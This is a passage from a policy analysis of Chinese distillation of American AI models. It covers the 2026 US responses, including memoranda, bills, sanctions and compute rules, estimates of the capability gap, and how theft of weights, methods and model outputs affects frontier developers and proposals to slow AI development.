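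Just Security gives three reasons for treating the cases differently. The distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, they work in a country where commercial AI can reach the army, and American authors can sue American developers in American courts. The last reason is good because authors have sued and won money, while a developer has little chance of collecting from a company in China. But if breaking a website's terms made copying theft, much of the data behind American models would be stolen too. The stronger American case rests on fraud and national security, and the Just Security article relies mainly on the second.

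### The American response in 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a White House memorandum, NSTM-4. It accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through proxy accounts and tricks that get around the models' restrictions. Kratsios promised to share intelligence on these campaigns with American companies and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also said the government would look for ways to punish offenders, but the memorandum itself penalised no one.

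**The State Department cable.** The next day the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments, Dawn reports. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and was meant partly to warn potential users about distilled models. It claimed that the campaigns deliberately strip out safety measures, though a distilled model can also lose its refusals without anyone intending it. American diplomats sent a separate protest to Beijing, which President Donald Trump was due to visit a few weeks later.

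At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese regulators offered to act against intellectual property theft. The offer committed them to very little, because the two governments disagree about whether distillation is theft.

The **Deterring American AI Model Theft Act** (H.R. 8283) would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the companies behind them. The government would then have to decide formally whether to put each company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. The bill would also authorise the president to freeze the companies' assets. According to Bloomberg, the draft covered entities in China and Russia.

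The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The full Congress does not appear to have passed it, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so on 15 November. The bill will lapse unless lawmakers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Critics think the bill defines distillation attacks too broadly. 何 (2026) explains in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, that the definition depends heavily on breaches of the terms of service, which a company can change whenever it likes. A private business would therefore partly decide what the government punishes. The critics want to limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, because the government might otherwise rely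 on claims from those companies' American competitors. Finally, they want the law to protect open-source work and safety research.

A less ambitious bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The US government does not appear to have added any of the six companies named in the September advisory to the Entity List for distillation, though some have faced restrictions for other reasons.

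| Company | Known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.AI | On the Entity List since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, for helping to modernise China's military |
| DeepSeek | A government committee approved a listing in 2025, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published it |
| Alibaba | Commerce listed a Singapore subsidiary, Apex, on 23 November 2026 over the risk of chip diversion; the parent company is contesting a separate Pentagon list |
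| Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | No reported listing |

The US delayed blacklisting DeepSeek for political reasons. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) cites two people who said the government had held back more than 100 approved listings to avoid raising tensions with China. By June, it had added nobody to the blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

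In Alibaba's case, the Commerce Department did not describe a specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* also reports that in late October a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions that came with the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Listed companies can therefore sometimes win challenges against the government in American courts.

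### The sanctions on Ding's network

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Rongshu, which offered Ding a job while he was copying Google's files, is not on the list.

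The legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security, foreign policy, the economy or financial stability. The government does not have to show that a foreign state ordered the theft or benefited from it. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first use of the act, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools. The October sanctions were the first under the act against Chinese entities.

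The State Department said that the theft occurred on or after 5 January 2023, the day the act became law. Ding had started copying files months earlier, so only what he took or did from that date can count under the act. He founded Zhisuan after almost all the uploads. The company could still have benefited from the files, but the trial produced no evidence that he ever reopened them.

The Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 1* (2026), blocks the fund's property and forbids Americans to do business with it, except to import goods. It also restricts loans from American banks. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) says Americans have until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with the sanctioned entities, except Zhisuan, which has no grace period.

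Zhisuan was tiny, so the sanctions probably matter much more to MiraclePlus. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, runs the programme, which has backed well-known Chinese AI and robotics companies. The State Department says MiraclePlus bought a stake in Zhisuan. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says nobody contacted it before announcing the sanctions. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, an investor that wants American partners now has a reason to ask founders where their technology came from.

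The government could use the act here without first proving that there were trade secrets, because a jury had already found that Ding stole some. It would have no such verdict to rely on against a distiller. Just Security advises against starting with this law because whether a model's answers can be trade secrets is still an open question.

### Whether penalties would deter

Just Security argues that distillation has a high expected benefit and an expected downside close to zero. It proposes to change this with penalties in three phases, each with clear conditions for lifting them.

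A Just Security proposal would escalate sanctions in phases. First, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Next, the president would declare a national emergency, stop American cloud companies from selling these developers compute for training, and freeze the assets of individuals and account resellers who took part in the campaigns. The last phase would freeze the developers' own assets and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept working with them. CNAS recommends a similar escalation, but it credits a legal analysis that the Just Security author co-wrote, so the two proposals are not independent.

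Export controls have a gap in the first phase because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers from an API as an export. A company on the Entity List may therefore still be able to buy these answers without violating export law, unless the developer refuses to sell them. Congress could close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, another pending bill. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions.

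Z.AI had been on the Entity List for well over a year when, according to the September advisory, it was using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to improve its own. This suggests that listing may not deter distillation, but the example is imperfect. The government had listed Z.AI for a different reason, and the company could not get off the list by stopping distillation. A company already on the list also has less to lose. Penalties that a company can escape by changing its behaviour might work better, but nobody has tried them on a company that distils other companies' models.

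China's government has promised to retaliate if the United States suppresses Chinese AI companies over distillation. On 26 October, a week after the sanctions on Ding's network, the Ministry of Commerce published draft rules on the protection of Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the ministry could ban foreign companies accused of infringement from investing in or trading with China and bar their staff from the country, even before any harm had occurred.

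Such bans would cost OpenAI and Anthropic little, because they do not sell their models in China. American companies with Chinese factories or customers have more to lose, and they may press their own government to hold back. Just Security considers limits on exports of critical minerals the more serious threat, because the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The unpublished listing of DeepSeek suggests that this kind of pressure already works.

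Better detection would not provoke China in the same way, but American law complicates it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are competitors, so they could face accusations of an illegal boycott if they agree on which customers to refuse. The Stored Communications Act also limits what a service may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far that covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may exchange technical signs of distillation, such as account details and coded fingerprints of suspicious requests. The two agencies gave similar reassurance about sharing cyber threat information in 2014.

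The most forceful recent American measure is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers certain data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Under guidance of 1 December, some operators will need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its foreign compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

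That estimate comes from an anonymous source and assumes the worst case, while the Commerce Department says it will decide requests one by one. The rule also applies to Chinese developers whether or not they have distilled an American model, so although it may slow distillers down, it gives them no reason to stop. With less compute, they might value American models' answers even more.

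## How theft changes the position of frontier developers

Stealing a model or method saves a developer only the time and money needed to match it independently. East German industries gained most from spying when they were already close to the Western level, and Chinese AI developers are now close to the American level. Being close makes stolen technology easier for them to use but leaves them less to gain from it.

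### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts measure how far a developer trails the leaders by its capability gap, the number of months its models take to match the leading models' scores. Epoch AI calculates this gap from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and accounts for their difficulty. By this measure, American companies have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

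In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

The gap looks smaller on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 found very different gaps for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the two indexes. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka used an early Artificial Analysis index and kept it unchanged so that scores from different years would be comparable.

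| Measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 months |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI's tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
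| Early Artificial Analysis index, calculated by Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity concerned about AI risks, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic estimates its lead over the big Chinese developers at six to 12 months. About half a year is therefore a reasonable working figure, but it could be wrong by several months in either direction.

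### What the measurements miss

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 78. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, but not for one they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 tests. Open-weight models, which include most of the best Chinese ones, were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

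According to scaling01, Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its index's weight to work by AI agents and short programming tasks. scaling01 regards the index as a guide to everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that the gap widens in CAISI's chart but stays fairly constant in Artificial Analysis's. CAISI also tested the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so ordinary customers get somewhat weaker performance than its scores suggest. Still, its figures of six and eight months are close to Epoch AI's average.

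Small differences in scores can also hide long delays. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. On an easy test, where both models get nearly everything right, a margin that small could represent a year of work or none. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 99 and 100 percent on a school mathematics competition but were 36 points apart on PortBench.

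The gap also depends on when it is measured, and it is smallest on the day the follower releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because Moonshot had released nothing better since.

**Unreleased models** are the largest omission. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published scores for three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model two weeks earlier. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders don't know how good they are.

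One earlier case illustrates the delay. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and released the similar Fable 5 in June. A comparison of public models in May would have left out Mythos Preview and understated Anthropic's lead by at least two months.

A lead of a given number of months represents a larger capability gap when progress is faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In 2026, however, open-weight models have been four months and 8 points behind, which implies a rate of about 24 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the research group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025,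 with a range of 1.3 to three times. A follower that stays six months behind may therefore be falling further behind in capability.

### The difference in compute

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China. It puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's, so the gap would be larger if Chinese companies had to rely on domestic chips. For now they also use American ones. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards in 2026, smuggled in some better chips, and rented many more in foreign data centres.

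A national total does not show how much compute any one company can use. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than those two, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese companies is probably smaller.

The final training run may be the part of model development for which a Chinese developer can most easily find the resources. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, some of them with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, roughly what a well-run Nvidia H100 can manage, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. A large Chinese technology company could probably obtain that many.

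The compute that frontier developers use outside their final training runs is harder to match. Epoch AI reports that developers spend most of their compute on experiments, many of which fail, and they need still more to serve customers. A developer with a tenth of the compute can train one good model, but it can run fewer of the experiments needed to learn how.

### What stolen weights are worth

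Suppose a follower is 6.5 months behind and steals the leader's newest model on the day the leader finishes it. The follower needs one month to get the model running. Without the theft, it would have had an equally good model after 6.5 months, so it gains up to 5.5 months. The table assumes that both companies otherwise keep their usual pace.

| Months after the theft | Months behind without it | Months behind with the stolen model | Gain in months |
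|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |

The follower's gain from theft fades because the leader keeps improving its models while the stolen copy stays the same. After 6.5 months, the follower's own latest model is as good as the stolen one.

A second theft would renew the gain. If the follower stole a new model every three months and needed one month to get each one running, it would stay between one and four months behind. Repeated theft would require lasting access to the leader's network or an employee who kept stealing, and each theft would give the leader another chance to notice.

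The follower could also build on the stolen model. It could train the model further, or use its outputs to train other models without the obstacles a distiller faces, because it could see the full reasoning and the probability of every word, and no one could close its account. If the model was good at AI research, the follower could use copies of it to develop the next model. This use is becoming more important, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research. None of these uses would keep the follower level with the leader for long unless the follower's own researchers and chips could also keep up.

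Stealing an unreleased model would help a follower more than stealing a released one. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public ones, the follower is really 9.5 months behind and could gain up to 8.5 months by stealing it. For a while, the follower would have a better model than any the leader's customers could buy.

The example may also understate the gain, because it assumes that a follower 6.5 months behind needs only 6.5 months to match today's best model. If progress at the frontier is speeding up, the follower will need longer. scaling01 projected from recent trends that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch, and that Moonshot might do it in nine, but those projections rest on a few models and have wide margins of error.

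### What algorithmic secrets are worth

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. That is about twice the rate in the older estimate that RAND cites for 2012 to 2023. The cost of being behind follows directly:

compute needed, as a multiple of the leader's = 6^(years behind in methods)

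A developer whose methods are a year old needs about six times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model. One whose methods are six months old needs 2.4 times as much. If a developer with year-old methods also has only a tenth of the leader's compute, its total disadvantage is sixtyfold. Stealing all of the leader's secrets would reduce this to tenfold.

Chinese developers would probably gain less than that. Their models trail by about half a year in total, and the shortage of compute must explain a good part of that gap, so their methods cannot generally be a full year behind.

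Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that methods matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need compute to test new methods.

In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. That 15.5-point gap equals more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. It came mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning, but some of it came from extra computing, so the method alone added somewhat less than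 15.5 points.

Yet OpenAI kept this lead for only a few months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that R1 took a tenth of the compute. Someone who stole OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement would have gained less than four months over DeepSeek. Once other teams see that something works, they know where to spend their effort, and that knowledge is a large part of the secret.

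SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. It found that open models took half as long to catch up in each new generation as in the one before. A secret is therefore most valuable before the product that uses it is released. A thief who takes it during development gains both the developer's head start and the time imitators would need after the release.

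The benefit of stealing a method can also depend on the size of the thief's training runs, because some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A university laboratory that stole such a method would gain almost nothing. A leading Chinese developer would probably gain most of the benefit, since its runs are perhaps ten times smaller than the largest American ones.

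For a company short of chips, a record of failed experiments may be worth as much as a successful method, because engineers can learn from it what not to try, and experiments use most of the compute. Anthropic seems to reason similarly. When METR published its study of the company's progress, Anthropic removed the parts that explained what was driving the acceleration. McCandlish said that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

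### What distillation is worth

A distiller has to wait for a model's release before it can start copying. If the leader uses a model internally for two months before release and the distiller needs two more to train on the model's answers, the distiller will be at least four months behind when its own model is ready, however many answers it buys.

Distillation can shorten the gap considerably within that limit. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that it reduces the compute a developer needs for broad abilities by several times. CNAS points out that it also moves some of the work to American servers, which generate the training text, so a Chinese developer can keep its own chips for other uses. Other Chinese developers can then lawfully download the resulting open-weight model and distil from it.

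If every Chinese developer relied only on distillation, their models would approach the best public American ones but not overtake them. Epoch AI thinks a company with little compute could pass the leaders only by innovating faster, while copying methods and distilling would mostly help it catch up. Catching up still matters because a company that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead.

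### Why chips and falling costs limit all three

Stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that the browser maker Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3. An intelligence service could easily find that many chips to serve a few hundred analysts. A company that wanted to serve millions of people, or run thousands of copies of the model to do research, would need far more.

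Stealing an algorithmic secret removes a rival's advantage in methods but leaves its advantage in chips, because a more efficient method multiplies whatever compute a developer already has. If a method makes training six times more efficient, a Chinese developer with 50,000 chips gets the equivalent of 300,000. An American rival with 500,000 chips and the same method gets the equivalent of three million, which is still ten times as much.

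Distillers need chips mainly for reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to make its own attempts at tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, accounted for about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and a projection that it will account for 55 percent in late 2026. A follower saves less by copying a model's text when more of the model's ability comes from post-training.

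A stolen model loses value as training costs fall. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reproduce a given model halves about every four and a half months. If a model took $100 million of compute to train, a developer who knew the latest methods could reproduce it for about $41 million six months later and $17 million after a year. A thief who steals an old model therefore saves very little. Companies and prosecutors often use the original training bill to describe a loss, but it is a poor measure of the thief's gain.

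The newest models are worth much more than older ones because building one takes months, however much a developer spends. A thief would therefore want the leader's unreleased work, and a developer with a limited security budget should protect its latest models and current research first.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official who was defending a policy told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people close to the companies under suspicion called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which competes with those companies, takes a similar position to the official's. It says Chinese developers have world-class talent but have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling on a large scale.

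The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most specific estimate, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours combines this with another estimate, that China's compute alone would put it 13 months behind. The observed gap is 6.5 months, and 80,000 Hours attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation. It compares the benefit to having four times as many chips.

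These figures support each other less than they seem to. If 16 times less compute means a delay of 13 months, then half of that delay corresponds to a factor of four, since four times four is 16. The comparison with chips therefore only restates the estimate of one half. The missing 6.5 months must also reflect everything else that helps a follower, including published research, hiring, its own engineering and any stolen secrets. Distillation is unlikely to account for all of it, so the estimate is more plausible as an upper limit.

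Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee on China in April 2026, said the campaigns were serious and the United States should prevent them, but they did not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. DeepSeek's work includes a way to shrink the memory that a model needs for a long text, and a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own attempts at a problem. DeepSeek could not have learned either method from the answers of another company's model, because those answers do not reveal how the company built it. R1's large gains from reinforcement learning alone also suggest that the campaigns do not fully explain Chinese progress.

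People who suspect that distillation plays a larger role point to timing. The blogger scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 also listed other explanations, including luck and the fact that followers know which direction to take, and had little confidence in the method. scaling01's trend lines for Epoch AI's index show no sign that Chinese models will catch up. A sudden benefit from distillation should appear there too, unless distillation helps mainly with the kinds of task that Artificial Analysis emphasises.

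Kimi K3 has been the main test case because the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to make it. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz concluded that distillation was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, which explains many of its gains, and its score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend. That is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump, but it doesn't show whether earlier distillation had raised the trend itself.

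K3 was also oddly weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in a web browser's code. K3 never gained full control, whereas the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The Decoder takes such results as support for the accusation. A distiller would find hacking harder to copy than ordinary programming, because American models refuse many hacking requests. But a company that cared more about ordinary programming would produce the same result.

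According to CNAS, China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may depend on American models to supply it. However, Qian reports that Chinese developers still buy specialised data.

Distillation is therefore a substantial help, but the US official's stronger claim remains unproven. The next few Chinese releases may provide better evidence, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models' reasoning much harder to extract. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. However, American restrictions on renting chips abroad began in the same month as some of these defences, so a wider gap would be consistent with both sides of the dispute.

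### Prices and returns on research

A frontier developer loses money to copying mainly through competition. A rival that has spent less on research can charge less. Chinese developers also often publish their weights, so any company with enough chips can offer their models for little more than they cost to run. In Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 30 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report containing these figures as partly advocacy.

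In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of them. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough. But other organisations told Understanding AI that they could not use Chinese models for legal or reputational reasons.

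The leading developers still earn most of the money. Closed models earned 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although that figure is now old. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' estimate. Interconnects explains why open and closed models can both prosper. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task collapses, but people pay for the best closed models because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

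A frontier developer therefore earns most of its return before an equally good and cheaper model appears, and copying shortens that period. Suppose that a developer spends $3 billion on the research behind a model and earns $600 million a month from it, after running costs, until such a competitor appears. It needs five months to recover its spending. If it has 6.5 months, it makes $900 million, but if copying reduces this to four months, it loses $600 million. The numbers are invented, and real customers leave gradually, but when research is expensive, a few months can make the difference between a profit and a loss. Epoch AI considers research costs the main reason that AI companies are not yet profitable.

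Only part of this pressure comes from theft. Chinese developers would sell cheap models even if they had never distilled anything, and American companies publish open-weight models too. Nobody has separated copying's effect on prices from the effect of ordinary competition.

Investors do not seem to have lost confidence. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, more than any company before it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, the US government had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Investors may have judged that a lead of a few months is enough, or that Anthropic will earn its money from services that a copied model does not replace. In Kao and Tadepalli's study of industrial espionage, victims' losses were concentrated in industries that spend little on research, which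 gives the investors' confidence some support.

Smaller developers are more exposed. A company six months behind the leaders sells a product much like the best open-weight models and has no newer one to move its customers to.

### Hiding reasoning and holding back models

To make distillation harder, developers now hide more of what their models do. This harms even customers who never notice a filter, because a lawyer or engineer who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning is less likely to find the step where it went wrong. Competition adds to the pressure to hide reasoning, since a developer that shows its model's reasoning gives away more than one that does not.

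Holding a model back altogether gives better protection against distillation, and the developer can still use the model to speed up its own research and to train smaller ones for sale. But the developer gives up revenue, and thieves have more reason to go after the weights because the hidden model becomes the most valuable thing on the developer's servers.

It is hard to tell how often fear of copying is the main reason developers hold back a model. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic held back their best models in the summer of 2026 mainly because of legal uncertainty over dangerous abilities such as hacking. A company may have several reasons for a delay and mention only the most respectable one.

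In either case, outsiders cannot test a model that they cannot use, so the public learns about dangerous abilities later. Outsiders also lost information when Anthropic removed passages from METR's report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. His reasons were partly commercial and partly about safety, since a faster rival would add to the risks that METR was studying. Protecting a company's secrets will often conflict with letting others check its safety. Evaluators who work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement can reduce the conflict, but readers then have to trust them.

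### Slowing down with a lead that can be stolen

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In an essay that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

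Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, which Anthropic estimates at six to 12 months. Dima notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so if one company slows down alone, an American rival will probably overtake it before a Chinese one does. Amodei wants a federal law partly for this reason. If the law slowed all the American companies together, the lead over China would limit how long they could delay.

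Theft makes that lead less dependable. Suppose all American developers stop training for four months when they are 6.5 months ahead. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace and steal nothing, they are still 2.5 months behind at the end. If one of them steals the best American model at the start, it catches up after a month. A stolen copy normally loses its value as the leader trains better models, but the pause prevents that, so the thief has the remaining three months to build on the model.

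During a pause, distillation does less harm than the theft of weights. Distillers get more time to copy the models already on sale, but they cannot reach unreleased ones. An American lead in unreleased models could survive several months of distillation but not one successful theft of weights, so a developer that intends to slow down has a particular reason to secure its weights first. During its own partial slowdown, Anthropic has been training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems, though by recent accounts its security is still too weak to stop a determined state.

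Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. A Chinese developer with a stolen model would still have to do the next stage of research with far less compute and without a leader to follow. It might progress slowly or not at all. American companies would not know whether it was progressing, or even whether a theft had taken place, and governments tend to assume the worst about rivals whose progress they cannot observe.

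Qian doubts that a larger lead would make anyone in Washington comfortable. Several people there told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would let the United States get further ahead and then slow down, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian argues that the fear persists whatever the measurements show, because people count China's electricity, data and engineers as advantages even where these do little for frontier models. "Get ahead first" could then be used to argue against regulation indefinitely. 80,000 Hours adds that some of those who warn most loudly about the race, including David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, have also pushed to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad.

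Qian is right that a lead without a target can never be large enough. But the possibility of theft is a better reason than electricity to fear that a lead is too small. Test scores measure how good a company's models are, but not whether someone else has a copy. To judge how long its companies could safely pause, a government would need to know both how many months they are ahead and how well they protect their model weights.

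Faster progress makes the decision harder. If METR's central estimate is right, a six-month lead now represents about twice as much progress as it did before October 2025, so a thief gains more by stealing it and the developer loses more. Safety researchers still have only six months, and the models they have to understand in that time are improving faster.
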